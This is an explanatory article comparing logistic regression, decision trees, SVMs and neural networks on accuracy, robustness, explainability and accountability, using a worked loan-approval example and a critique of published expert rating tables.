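# Logistic regression, decision trees, SVMs and neural networks in high-stakes use: accuracy, robustness, explainability and accountability compared

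## The four model families and the four properties

Logistic regression, decision trees, support vector machines (SVMs) and neural networks are four families of machine learning model that learn from past examples to sort cases into classes. Lenders use these models to judge loan applications, doctors to estimate a patient's risk, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and engineers to catch faults in systems that can injure people. Anyone choosing among them will probably come across a table that rates each family high, medium or low on accuracy, robustness, explainability and accountability. To judge such a table, a reader needs to know how each family reaches a decision, what the four properties mean, and how researchers measure them.

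A use is high-stakes when a single wrong output, such as a false positive or a false negative, can do someone serious harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out that machine learning developed on low-stakes tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, counts healthcare and criminal justice among the fields with high-stakes decisions. Not every use in these fields is high-stakes, though. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, list outlining the chambers of the heart among the tasks that probably need no interpretable model, because a person can check and correct the outline afterwards.

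### Learning from labelled cases

All four families do supervised classification. The developer starts with a table of past cases, with one row per case, a column for each feature, and a final column for the label, which is the right answer. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels reasonably well.

Suppose a bank has records of past borrowers with two features, income (x₁) and debt (x₂). Both are in standard units, so 0 is the average for applicants and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Borrowers who repaid are labelled "approve" and those who defaulted are labelled "refuse". A new applicant at (1.0, 0.5) has an income one standard deviation above average and debt half a standard deviation above average.

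*Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009), a set of class notes, stresses that the training data are only a sample. The aim is to do well on cases outside that sample. A model can fit its training data too closely, which is called overfitting. Faouzi and Colliot (2023), in *Classic machine learning methods*, compare such a model to a person who learns a book by heart and can solve only the exercises in it. Developers therefore hold back some labelled cases as test data and score the model on those. They usually split the data at random, as Lipton (2016) observes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, so the training and test cases come from the same population. A good test score is therefore evidence of how the model will perform on similar cases, but little evidence of how it will perform on different ones.

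### How each family decides

**Logistic regression** multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and turns the total into a probability. Suppose training produced the formula x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5 for the score. The applicant has x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0.5, so the score is 1.0 − 1.0 + 0.5 = 0.5. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), converts this score into a probability of 0.62 for "approve", and the bank approves any application with a probability above one half.

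Each weight shows exactly how a feature changes the odds of approval, which are the probability of approval divided by the probability of refusal. The score is the logarithm of the odds, so raising a feature by one unit multiplies the odds by e raised to its weight, a multiplier called the odds ratio. One more unit of income multiplies the odds of approval by e¹, about 2.7, and one more unit of debt multiplies them by e⁻², about 0.14. This decision is just as easy to explain. Income added 1.0 to the score and debt subtracted 1.0, so the starting value of 0.5 decided the outcome.

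That reading holds only with the other features fixed, and it depends on which other features the model contains. In Lipton's example, the weight linking flu risk to vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, repeat a warning from the statistical literature that comparing odds ratios between models with different variables is unsafe, even for a model as simple as logistic regression.

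**A decision tree** is a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in a leaf, which holds the answer. The bank's tree has three leaves. The bank refuses anyone with debt above 0.6. It approves the rest if their income is above 0.2 and refuses them otherwise. The applicant is approved, and the reason is the path through the tree: debt at most 0.6 and income above 0.2.

The tree refuses an applicant with income 5.0 and debt 0.61 because nothing makes up for failing the first test. The logistic model gives the same applicant a 99% probability of approval because its weighted sum lets a high income offset a high debt. Classical training builds a tree greedily, choosing the question that best separates the classes at each step without reconsidering earlier ones.

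**A support vector machine (SVM)** can be pictured by plotting past borrowers on a sheet of paper. If a straight line can separate those who repaid from those who defaulted, many slightly different lines can too. The SVM is the line with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training case on either side. *Introduction to Machine Learning* gives the intuition that a line very close to some training cases would misclassify new cases only slightly different from them. The training cases that fix the line's position are called support vectors, and removing any of the others would not move the line. Real classes usually overlap, so the developer also sets a penalty for cases inside the margin or on the wrong side of the line.

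A linear SVM, like logistic regression, has one weight per feature. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that both the training problem and the final score use the data only through inner products between pairs of cases. An inner product is a crude measure of similarity, so the developer can make the SVM nonlinear by replacing it with a different measure, called a kernel. The most common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−γ‖x − z‖²), which equals 1 when cases x and z are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate controlled by γ. The score of a new case is then a constant plus a sum over support vectors, each adding or subtracting its similarity to the new case times a weight found in training.

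Suppose the bank's SVM has γ = 1, a constant of zero and two support vectors of weight 1: a borrower at (1.5, 0.5) who repaid and one at (0.5, 1.0) who defaulted. The applicant's similarity to the first is 0.78 and to the second 0.61. The score is 0.78 − 0.61 = 0.17, which is positive, so the answer is again "approve". A person can read this as a comparison with past borrowers, in which the applicant is more like the one who repaid than the one who defaulted, but no step of the calculation isolates the effect of debt. With hundreds of support vectors, a loan officer could no longer repeat the comparison to a customer.

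The SVM's score is also not a probability. *Support Vector Machines*, in the documentation for the widely used software library scikit-learn, describes the usual fix of fitting a logistic regression to the scores. It warns that the SVM may still label a case positive when the estimated probability of a positive is below one half.

**A neural network** passes the features through intermediate quantities called hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum and, in the common design, replaces a negative result with zero. The bank's network has two:

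- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) = 0.5
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 0.5

Its score is h₁ − 0.5h₂ − 0.15 = 0.10, and the applicant gets the loan.

Each step can be calculated by hand, but the reason for the result is harder to state. The unit h₁ looks like a surplus of income over debt. The unit h₂ is positive only when income and debt together exceed 1, and it has no obvious name. The effect of a feature also depends on the applicant's values. Around this applicant, both units are active and the formula simplifies to 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 0.35, so more income raises the score and more debt lowers it. For a person with income 0.8 and debt 1.0, h₁ is zero, and slightly more income only raises h₂, which lowers the score. A careful reader can find this oddity in a network with eight nonzero numbers. Deep networks have millions of parameters, as Barredo Arrieta and colleagues note, so nobody could find such an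 oddity in them by reading.

### A family and a trained model

Each of those four models was a small, specific example of its family. A decision tree may have 5 leaves or 5,000. If the larger tree is balanced, it classifies any applicant with at most 13 questions, but no one could keep the whole tree in mind. An SVM gives a weight for every feature with a linear kernel but not with an RBF kernel, so a single explainability rating for "SVM" must be wrong for one of them. Logistic regression is much harder for a person to understand with ten thousand computed features than with ten named ones.

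A model's settings matter as much as its size. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods and limited its ordinary decision trees to a depth of six or less to keep them readable, so its accuracy results for those trees are results for shallow trees. A mathematical proof can cover every model in a family, but extending a measurement to the whole family takes a further argument, because the measurement covers only the models someone trained, on the data they used, under the test they ran.

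Many comparisons also include two model types related to the four families. A tree ensemble, such as a random forest or gradient boosting, combines the outputs of many decision trees. A generalised additive model adds up one curve per feature, so a person can plot how each feature affects the score.

### Accuracy

Strictly, accuracy is the share of test cases a model classifies correctly. It is misleading when one class is rare. If 95 of every 100 applicants repay, a rule that approves everybody is 95% accurate but doesn't help the bank identify the five who won't repay.

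For this reason, many studies instead report AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5, as does the approve-everybody rule, and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUC doesn't depend on where the bank sets its cut-off. It also doesn't show whether applicants given a 62% probability of repaying do so 62% of the time.

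Easy test cases can inflate a model's AUC, so two AUCs are comparable only when they come from the same test cases. Rudin, Chen and colleagues describe a case from fertility medicine in which the reported AUC was too high because the sample included many obvious cases. Suppose a lending model is tested on ten bad borrowers who are hard to identify, and it ranks good borrowers above them 60% of the time, for an AUC of 0.60. Adding ninety bad borrowers whom any model would rank at the bottom raises the AUC to 0.96, even though the model hasn't changed.

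### Robustness

Robustness is a model's ability to keep working when its inputs are not what the developer expected. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) uses the word for everything from natural changes in the data to people gaming the model. The term covers three situations, and a model can do well in one and badly in another.

One kind of change is noise, such as a clerk's typing error in the income field. Another is a shift in the data, as when the bank trains on applicants from good years and a recession then changes the whole population of applicants. Billa and colleagues tested for this by comparing scores on ordinary test data with scores on test data that deliberately diverged from the training data. The third is deliberate change by someone who wants a particular output. In Lipton's example, the credit-scoring company FICO trained models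 with logistic regression and used debt ratio as a feature. Borrowers can improve that ratio by requesting a higher credit limit while spending the same amount, which raises their score without changing their ability to repay.

Random noise and deliberate changes to the inputs need different tests because an adversary chooses the direction that is worst for the model. A random error of 0.1 in each feature will often push income and debt in ways that cancel out, whereas a person trying to get a loan will shift each in the direction that helps their application.

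Tests against deliberate change set a perturbation budget, the largest change the test allows. With a budget of 0.1 per feature, the applicant's income may move anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1 and the debt between 0.4 and 0.6. Any point in that range that the model misclassifies is an adversarial example. Robust accuracy is the share of test cases that the model classifies correctly under every change within the budget, so it can never exceed ordinary accuracy. Readers can interpret it only if they know the budget and how the test measures the size of a change, since a model may classify most cases correctly at a budget of 0.05 and few at 0.2. Developers can raise robust accuracy by adversarial training, which fits the model to deliberately altered examples. Robust accuracy depends on the distance between cases and the model's decision boundary, which can be calculated exactly for some model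 families.

### Explainability

People can get an explanation of a model's output in two ways. They can use an interpretable model, whose workings they can follow, or they can apply a separate method afterwards to a model they cannot follow, which yields a post hoc explanation. Explainability covers both. It also depends on the audience, because an explanation that satisfies an engineer may not help an applicant, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues include the audience in their definition for this reason.

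Lipton distinguishes three senses in which a model can be transparent in itself:

- *Simulatability*: a person can take in the whole model and work through its calculation in reasonable time.
- *Decomposability*: each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning of its own.
- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training procedure well enough to prove things about it, for instance that it will arrive at a unique solution.

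The ranking of the families depends on which sense of transparency is used. Logistic regression with a few readable features is simulatable, decomposable and algorithmically transparent. A small tree is simulatable and decomposable, but greedy training doesn't guarantee the best tree. Billa and colleagues included a newer algorithm that searches for provably optimal trees, which took up to a hundred times as long. The RBF-kernel SVM is not simulatable once it has many support vectors, but its training problem has no false optima, so it is more algorithmically transparent than the ordinary tree. Deep networks lack algorithmic transparency because their training relies on heuristics that don't guarantee the best solution.

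Lipton concludes that no family is interpretable by nature. A deep enough tree or a linear model with enough features may be less transparent than a compact neural network. The bank's network with two hidden units supports this.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, one of the two post hoc explanation methods that dominate the literature. LIME makes many altered copies of one case, runs the model on all of them and fits a small linear model to the results, giving the copies closest to the original the most influence. It outputs a short list of features with weights. If a model classes a patient as having flu, the list might show that sneezing and headache counted for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counted against it.

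Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to an RBF-kernel SVM that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, LIME showed that the prediction relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message header. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This problem did not lower the test accuracy, because the test posts had the same pattern.

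*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which gives each feature a number for a particular case. These numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output. For a linear model with independent features, each number is the weight times the feature's distance from its average. The applicant's logistic score thus splits into a base of 0.5, +1.0 for income and −1.0 for debt, which could also be read directly from the weights.

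SHAP needs more calculation for the network, because a feature's effect depends on which features were added before it. A simple version uses the average value for any feature not yet added. With both features at their average of zero, the score is −0.15. Adding income first raises the score by 1.00, and adding debt then lowers it by 0.75. Adding debt first changes nothing, and adding income then raises the score by 0.25. Averaging the two orders gives +0.625 for income and −0.375 for debt, which combine with the starting score of −0.15 to give 0.10.

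A linear model like LIME's, fitted to income and debt close to the applicant's, would recover the local formula, with a weight of 0.5 for income and −1.5 for debt. SHAP ranks income first and the local fit ranks debt first, but both are correct. SHAP divides up the gap between this applicant and an average one, while the local fit gives the effect of a small change from the applicant's current income and debt. A refused customer asking what to change next would want the local fit.

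Researchers disagree about whether post hoc explanations belong in high-stakes work. Rudin argues that they perpetuate bad practice and that developers should build interpretable models instead. Defenders argue that these methods work on any model, including accurate ones that no one can read, so nobody has to give up predictive performance for an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is highly nonlinear even close to the case being explained.

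Explainability also has no agreed unit of measurement. Researchers count leaves or nonzero weights, check how closely an explanation matches the model, or test what people can do with it. Billa and colleagues declined to score interpretability across families, and they found it counter-intuitive that an earlier study's criteria ranked decision trees low.

### Traceability and accountability

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records how a decision came about. A lender needs it if the applicant later defaults, or if a similar applicant complains of a refusal. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) use the example of a bank whose chatbot gave a customer unsuitable mortgage advice. Investigators would need to know which version of the model was running, with what settings, who had approved it and whether anyone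 had made emergency changes. A lender would need the same records for a three-leaf decision tree. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) extends traceability beyond a log of outputs to include how people built the system and for what purpose.

Cooper and colleagues use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an actor has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can question, judge and possibly sanction it. Applying this definition requires specifying who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications of language models, divides the relation into an actor, a forum, standards, a process and consequences, and requires all five for accountability to exist. For the loan, these might be the head of credit risk, a regulator, the bank's lending policy, a complaints procedure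 and a fine.

Traceability and accountability have no usual score like AUC. One can test traceability by picking an old decision and trying to rebuild it from the files, and accountability by checking whether each of its five elements is present and works in practice. A bank that logs every output of its model but owes no one an explanation can pass the first test and fail the second. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) makes this point about software standards, whose definitions of traceability come close to including justification, even though a traced record contains no assessment of whether a decision was justified.

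None of the five elements is a kind of model. Replacing the bank's neural network with its decision tree would not change the regulator, the policy or the fine, though it might help the head of credit risk explain the refusal. A rating of "high accountability" for decision trees could therefore mean, at most, that they make such explanations easier.

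## Expert judgement: tables and charts that rank the models

Most published rankings of the four families are expert opinion. An expert sums up their reading and experience as a word, a number of stars or a position on a chart. These ratings are evidence, but their value depends on what the experts based them on and whether other experts agree.

### Seven rankings

Perhaps the best-known table comes from a standard graduate textbook on statistical learning. It rates neural networks, SVMs, trees and two other methods as good, fair or poor on nine characteristics, but leaves out logistic regression. The ratings are meant for a company with large, messy commercial datasets and little time for tuning. Kotsiantis (2007), in *Supervised Machine Learning*, rates six methods from one to four stars on thirteen characteristics and also leaves out logistic regression. Patel (2003), in *Comparison of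 Data Mining techniques*, a handout for a course at MIT, includes logistic regression but not SVMs.

A chart from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, plots performance against explainability for a range of techniques (Gunning and Aha, 2019, *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*). On this chart, deep learning (neural networks with many layers) has the highest performance and the lowest explainability. Decision trees have the lowest performance and the highest explainability, and SVMs lie in between.

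Barredo Arrieta and colleagues sort models by the three senses of transparency that Lipton distinguished. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues list the pros and cons of each type of model. They wrote as a working group from companies such as Airbus, Renault and the French railway SNCF, whose products need safety certification. MinnaLearn's *The need for explainable AI*, an online course for non-specialists, has a short table of the models' complexity and interpretability.

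The table below sets their ratings side by side. A dash means that the source does not rate that family.

| Property and source | Logistic regression | Decision tree | SVM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | | | | |
| The textbook | – | poor | good | good |
| Kotsiantis | – | 2 stars | 4 stars | 3 stars |
| Patel | medium | medium | – | high |
| Gunning and Aha | – | lowest | between | highest |
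| **Explainability** | | | | |
| The textbook | – | fair | poor | poor |
| Kotsiantis | – | 4 stars | 1 star | 1 star |
| Patel | high | high | – | low |
| Gunning and Aha | – | highest | between | lowest |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | transparent | transparent | fails all three senses | fails all three senses |
| Delseny and colleagues | easily interpretable | easier than a network | easily interpretable | harder than a tree |
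| MinnaLearn | – | high | medium | very low |
| **Resistance to outliers** | | | | |
| The textbook | – | good | poor | poor |
| Patel | medium to low | high | – | high to medium |
| **Resistance to noise** | | | | |
| Kotsiantis | – | 2 stars | 2 stars | 2 stars |
| **Resistance to irrelevant features** | | | | |
| The textbook | – | good | poor | poor |
| Kotsiantis | – | 3 stars | 4 stars | 1 star |
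| Patel | high | medium to low | – | low |

### Accuracy and explainability

The experts agree on one comparison, between decision trees and neural networks. All who rate both consider trees more explainable, and those who also rate accuracy consider networks more accurate. This agreement is some evidence, but weaker than seven independent opinions would be, because some of the experts drew on earlier work. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' trade-off chart was inspired by DARPA's, and MinnaLearn's table was inspired by a single engineering paper.

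Experts disagree most about the explainability of SVMs, with ratings that range from "easily interpretable" to failing every test. Much of the disagreement depends on the kernel. Delseny and colleagues list SVMs under linear models. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues make no exception for linear kernels, and they fail SVMs even on algorithmic transparency, although any optimum that SVM training finds is the global one. MinnaLearn rates SVMs medium, but says in its course text that readers need a separate explanation method to make sense of an SVM's output.

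The rankings also differ on whether SVMs or neural networks are more accurate. Kotsiantis ranks SVMs first, the textbook ranks the two equal, and the DARPA chart ranks deep learning first. Some of this difference is probably because Kotsiantis was writing in 2007, before deep networks came to dominate work on images and speech.

Few of these ratings are based on measurements. Kotsiantis attributes the whole star table to "existing empirical and theoretical studies" without linking any study to any cell. Some of the stars also don't quite match the text. Neural networks get three stars for accuracy and trees get two, although Kotsiantis writes that networks usually do as well as trees, "but seldom better". The stars also don't show how accuracy depends on the data. According to Kotsiantis, SVMs and neural networks tend to do much better on continuous features and need large samples to reach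 their best accuracy, while trees and rule-based methods tend to do better on categorical features.

The textbook gives reasons for its ratings and reports test results from one dataset, in which models identified spam from 57 features of each email. A single tree misclassified 8.7% of the test emails, a generalised additive model 5.5% and gradient boosting 4.5%, with a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. These results support the "poor" rating for a single tree, though only on one dataset. They do not support the "good" ratings for SVMs and neural networks, because the comparison included neither.

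Gunning and Aha call their chart "notional", meaning that it illustrates an idea and does not plot data, and its axes have no units. The word appeared early on, beside the explainability axis on slides from an industry day for the programme, which DARPA (2025) has released. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a later DARPA presentation, kept the label and dated the techniques "circa 2016". The chart was meant to motivate research into methods that would score well on both axes.

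Gunning and Aha also set a standard for explainability that their own chart does not meet. They write that researchers must judge explanations by how much they help people, which requires experiments that measure users' satisfaction, understanding, task performance and trust. The programme's first formal evaluations took place in late 2018, about two years after the date on Turek's version of the chart. Rudin has criticised the chart, and other researchers have since tested its assumed ranking with real users.

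Barredo Arrieta and colleagues base their ratings on definitions. They downgrade trees and logistic regression from simulatable to only algorithmically transparent as the models grow and their features get more complex. These ratings are more useful than a bare "high" because they include the conditions under which they hold. SVMs and multi-layer networks get three crosses with no conditions, so a network with two hidden units gets the same rating as one with millions of parameters.

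Their table also marks logistic regression as needing no post hoc explanation, but in the text they acknowledge that a lay audience may need one, mainly pictures. They cite an experiment in which people estimated outcomes correctly 10% of the time when given probabilities and 46% when given natural frequencies, such as "8 in 100". This is one of the few measurements of explainability in these sources, and it concerns how a result is presented, regardless of the model.

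Barredo Arrieta and colleagues expect the trade-off only when the pattern to be learned is complex and the data cover a wide range of cases and are plentiful enough to train a complex model. On well-structured data with good features, they see no reason why a more complex model should be more accurate. They call their own version of the chart tentative.

In medicine, *Comparing different supervised machine learning algorithms for disease prediction* lists the user's lack of access to the exact decision-making process as a limitation of neural networks. The difficulty is more in interpreting the process than in seeing it, since every step of the bank's small network was visible but it was unclear what the steps meant.

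### Robustness and accountability

No source in the table rates the families on robustness as a whole. The ratings cover several narrower properties, which do not go together.

Trees handle outliers well, as their "good" rating indicates, because each split tests only whether a value is above or below a threshold, not by how much. Suppose a clerk enters the example applicant's income as 10 when it should be 1.0. Both values are above the 0.2 threshold in the bank's tree, so its answer stays the same, whereas the logistic score jumps from 0.5 to 9.5. This holds for any ordinary tree, as long as the error doesn't carry the value across a threshold.

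A decision tree that is robust to outliers can still be easy to manipulate through small, well-aimed changes. If the same applicant's debt rises from 0.5 to 0.61, the tree refuses the loan because its threshold is 0.6. The logistic score falls only to 0.28, and that model still approves.

Delseny and colleagues call trees "unstable", which is a separate problem from sensitivity to outliers. Kotsiantis explains that a learning method is unstable if a small change in the training data can produce a very different model. A tree can therefore ignore an extreme value in one applicant's form and still change shape when the bank adds a few dozen old loans to the training data. For a lender who has to explain why this year's rules differ from last year's, instability may matter more than sensitivity to outliers.

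The experts contradict one another on how well models handle irrelevant features. The textbook rates SVMs poor, while Kotsiantis gives them four stars, the top mark. Different sources give trees "good", three stars, and medium to low. The textbook rates neural networks poor at resisting outliers, while Patel's handout rates them high to medium. Delseny and colleagues describe trees as unable to cope with missing data, while the textbook and Patel give them top marks. Both views can be right, since some tree software has a rule for empty cells and other software rejects them. The contradictions over irrelevant features and outliers are harder to reconcile because the tables name no dataset, settings or test.

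The ratings for noise are also hard to trace. Kotsiantis describes most decision trees as resistant to noise because developers prune them, removing branches that fit chance patterns in the training data. The star table still gives trees two stars for noise, the same as SVMs and neural networks and one fewer than naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method.

None of the seven sources rates any family on accountability. Delseny and colleagues come closest with "auditability", which they define as how far an independent party can examine a system's development and verification. They list it among the properties a certified system needs but do not rate model families on it. Their argument about trees concerns explainability, though they add that a tree's list of decisions can serve as a detailed specification for the software.

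### A ranking turned into numbers

Atrey, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off*, went further than stars. They asked 20 experts to rate six models from 1 (most interpretable) to 5 (least) on three criteria:

- simplicity, or how straightforward the model's structure is
- transparency, or how easily a person can understand its workings
- explainability, or how well someone can justify its predictions

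They combined the average ratings with the number of parameters in each model. The largest value in each column serves as the yardstick, and all four of the largest belong to BERT, a pretrained language model. A higher score means a less interpretable model:

score = 0.2 × (simplicity ÷ 4.60) + 0.2 × (transparency ÷ 4.40) + 0.2 × (explainability ÷ 4.50) + 0.4 × (parameters ÷ 183.7 million)

| Model | Simplicity | Transparency | Explainability | Parameters | Published score | Score from the formula | Same formula without BERT |
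|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.55 | 1.70 | 1.55 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| SVM | 3.10 | 3.15 | 3.25 | 20,131 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Neural network | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.20 | 67,845 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| BERT | 4.60 | 4.40 | 4.50 | 183.7 million | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

The formula gives slightly lower scores than the published ones for the first three models. The gaps are too large to come from rounding, but they don't change the order.

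The parameter count carries 40% of the weight in the score and was supposed to add an objective element to the experts' opinions. But each model's count is divided by BERT's 183.7 million, so only BERT gets the full 0.4. The neural network, with 67,845 parameters, gets about 0.00015, and the SVM gets less than a third of that. For the model families compared here, the score therefore depends almost entirely on the experts' opinions.

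The last column of the table shows how much the scores depend on which models are in the study. Without BERT, the neural network becomes the reference model in every column, and its score rises from 0.54 to 1.00. Its lead over the SVM grows from 0.12 to 0.41, even though both models and the experts' ratings are unchanged.

The parameter counts seem to describe much smaller models than those in the accuracy tests. A network with Atrey and colleagues' layers (512 hidden units, then 128, then 5 outputs) has exactly 67,845 parameters if it has two input features. Logistic regression with two features and two classes has three parameters (two weights and a constant). But a model that classifies reviews by their words has one feature for every word in its vocabulary, often thousands, so logistic regression needs tens of thousands of weights to predict one of five ratings.

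Each model also needs a way to turn text into numbers, and Atrey and colleagues scored three methods according to what they call established perceptions in the field. Word counts score 0.25, TF-IDF, which gives more weight to distinctive words, scores 0.50, and Word2Vec, which represents words by the words that appear near them, scores 0.75. This score is added to the model's own, and a lower total means a more interpretable system. A neural network on word counts scores 0.82 and logistic regression on Word2Vec scores 0.97, so the network ranks as more interpretable. This is a sensible reminder that unreadable inputs make an unreadable model, but the size of the effect comes entirely from the three method scores, which nobody measured.

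Atrey and colleagues did measure accuracy. They took 40,000 Amazon reviews, 10,000 in each of four product categories, and had the models predict the star rating. With five equally common ratings, guessing gets 20% right. The results with TF-IDF were:

| Reviews | Logistic regression | SVM | Neural network | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones and accessories | 48.07% | 48.03% | 48.80% | 53.82% |
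| Office products | 53.80% | 55.70% | 54.57% | 55.79% |
| Automotive | 49.93% | 49.77% | 48.13% | 55.13% |
| Video games | 50.23% | 49.23% | 51.63% | 53.53% |

On automotive reviews, the first three models in the experts' interpretability ranking are in the same order for accuracy, so choosing a more interpretable model among them did not mean losing accuracy. Across all four categories and three text encodings, the neural network beat logistic regression in 7 of 12 comparisons and the SVM in 6. The encoding mattered more than the experts' ranking. The network beat both other models in every category with word counts, but lost to both in every category with Word2Vec.

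Atrey and colleagues conclude that accuracy generally improves as interpretability falls, with exceptions. Much of that trend comes from the two extremes. VADER, a set of hand-written rules for judging the mood of a text, was right only 25% to 32% of the time, and BERT was right 54% to 56% of the time. But VADER's developers built it for social media, while this version of BERT had already been trained on product reviews, so the gap partly reflects how well each suited the task.

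Logistic regression, the simplest classifier, did even better against the neural network when BERT's output was added as an extra input, winning 11 of 12 comparisons. Its accuracy on office products with TF-IDF was 58.97%, the highest in the study and better than BERT alone. The study tested one neural network design on one kind of text, and it included no decision trees, so it can't test the comparison on which the experts agree most.

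### What an ordinal rating can carry

Stars and words like "high" are ordinal ratings, which put things in order without showing how far apart they are. On the phone reviews, BERT was the most accurate, followed by the neural network, logistic regression and the SVM. A ranking hides that BERT led the neural network by 5 percentage points, while logistic regression led the SVM by only 0.04 points, or 4 reviews in 10,000.

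Ordinal ratings also have no common scale across columns. Anyone who adds up a row in Kotsiantis's table assumes that one star of accuracy is worth one star of explanation, but nothing in the table establishes that. Any total needs weights from outside the table.

The ranking can depend on how the criteria are weighted. Kotsiantis gives decision trees two stars for accuracy, two for tolerance to noise and four for explanation, and gives SVMs four, two and one. A lender that has to tell every refused customer why might reasonably weight accuracy at 0.3, tolerance to noise at 0.2 and explanation at 0.5. The tree then scores 0.6 + 0.4 + 2.0 = 3.0 and the SVM 1.2 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 2.1. A laboratory that screens samples before a technician retests the positives might care mostly about accuracy and just as reasonably choose weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The tree then scores 2.4 and the SVM 3.0. With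 these star ratings, the tree scores higher whenever the weight on explanation is more than two-thirds of the weight on accuracy.

Even when people agree on the weights, the ranking can still depend on how many points each star rating is worth, which is arbitrary. With weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the tree scores 2.8 and the SVM 2.6. If four stars marks an exceptional model and is worth 10 points, with the other ratings unchanged, the SVM scores 5.6 and the tree 5.2, even though the star ratings are still in the same order.

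If one model is rated at least as high as another in every column and higher in at least one, it ranks above the other however the ratings are spaced and the columns weighted, as long as every column has some weight. On these three characteristics, the SVM ranks above the neural network in Kotsiantis's table because it has one more star for accuracy and the same number for the other two. That conclusion depends on the accuracy ratings being right, and the DARPA chart reverses them, putting the neural network ahead of the SVM.

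### The case for a first filter

Most of the experts made modest claims for their tables. Patel's heading reads "Guidelines (… and only guidelines)". Kotsiantis hoped to help practitioners "not to select a wholly inappropriate algorithm" and held that no method performs best on every dataset. According to the textbook, people seldom know in advance which method will do best on a given problem.

The tables are defensible for that limited purpose. A hospital manager or credit officer with no training in the field can't test every method, and a page of condensed experience is a better guide than publicity. Some of the entries are also based on how a type of model works. For example, someone with many outliers in their data and no time to clean them has good reason to try a decision tree early.

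Filtering models with a table can eliminate the best candidate. Someone who dropped logistic regression because a table rated it "medium" would have lost the most accurate model in the office products test. A cautious user would therefore use a table to rule out a model family only for a reason that applies to their own case, and would keep at least one simple model as a candidate. MinnaLearn similarly advises starting with the simplest model that does the job. For accuracy, Kotsiantis recommends estimating how well each remaining candidate performs on the actual problem and choosing the best.

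## What can be proved about robustness

The expert tables include no test of robustness, but a model's robustness to deliberate changes to a single case can be measured by calculating the size of the smallest change to the input that makes the model give a different answer. This size is the case's distance from the decision boundary. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) call the search for the smallest change the optimal evasion problem. A correctly classified case counts towards robust accuracy when its distance is larger than the perturbation budget.

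The distance depends on how one measures a change. Common measures are the largest change to any one feature, the straight-line distance between the old and new inputs, and the total of the changes to all features.

### The loan applicant's distances

For a linear model, the distance has a formula. If an adversary may change every feature by up to ε, the worst they can do is push each one in the harmful direction, which moves the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The decision flips once this uses up the whole score:

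distance = |score| ÷ (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

The applicant's logistic score is 0.5 and the weights are 1 and −2, so the distance is 0.5/3 = 0.167. Lowering income to 0.833 and raising debt to 0.667 brings the score to zero. The other measures of distance change only the divisor, which is called the dual norm of the weights. The divisor is the square root of the sum of squared weights for straight-line distance, and the largest absolute weight for total change.

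Each leaf of a decision tree covers a rectangular region, so the distance is the gap between the applicant and the nearest region with the other answer. The applicant's debt is 0.1 below the threshold of 0.6, and crossing that threshold would cause a refusal. Income would have to fall by 0.8 to cause one, so the distance is the smaller change, 0.1.

There is no general formula for the distance to the decision boundary of an SVM with an RBF kernel, but the bank's SVM is simple enough to solve. Its two support vectors have equal and opposite influence, so the score is zero at every point equally far from both. Those points form the line 2x₁ − x₂ = 1.25, and the applicant's distance from it is 0.25/3 = 0.083.

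Near the applicant, the neural network's score is 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 0.35. The applicant's score is 0.10, so the distance is 0.10/2 = 0.05. Both hidden units stay active under any change this small, so the local formula is exact.

| Model | Largest change to one feature | Straight-line distance | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.167 | 0.224 | 0.250 |
| Decision tree | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
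| SVM (RBF kernel) | 0.083 | 0.112 | 0.125 |
| Neural network | 0.050 | 0.063 | 0.067 |

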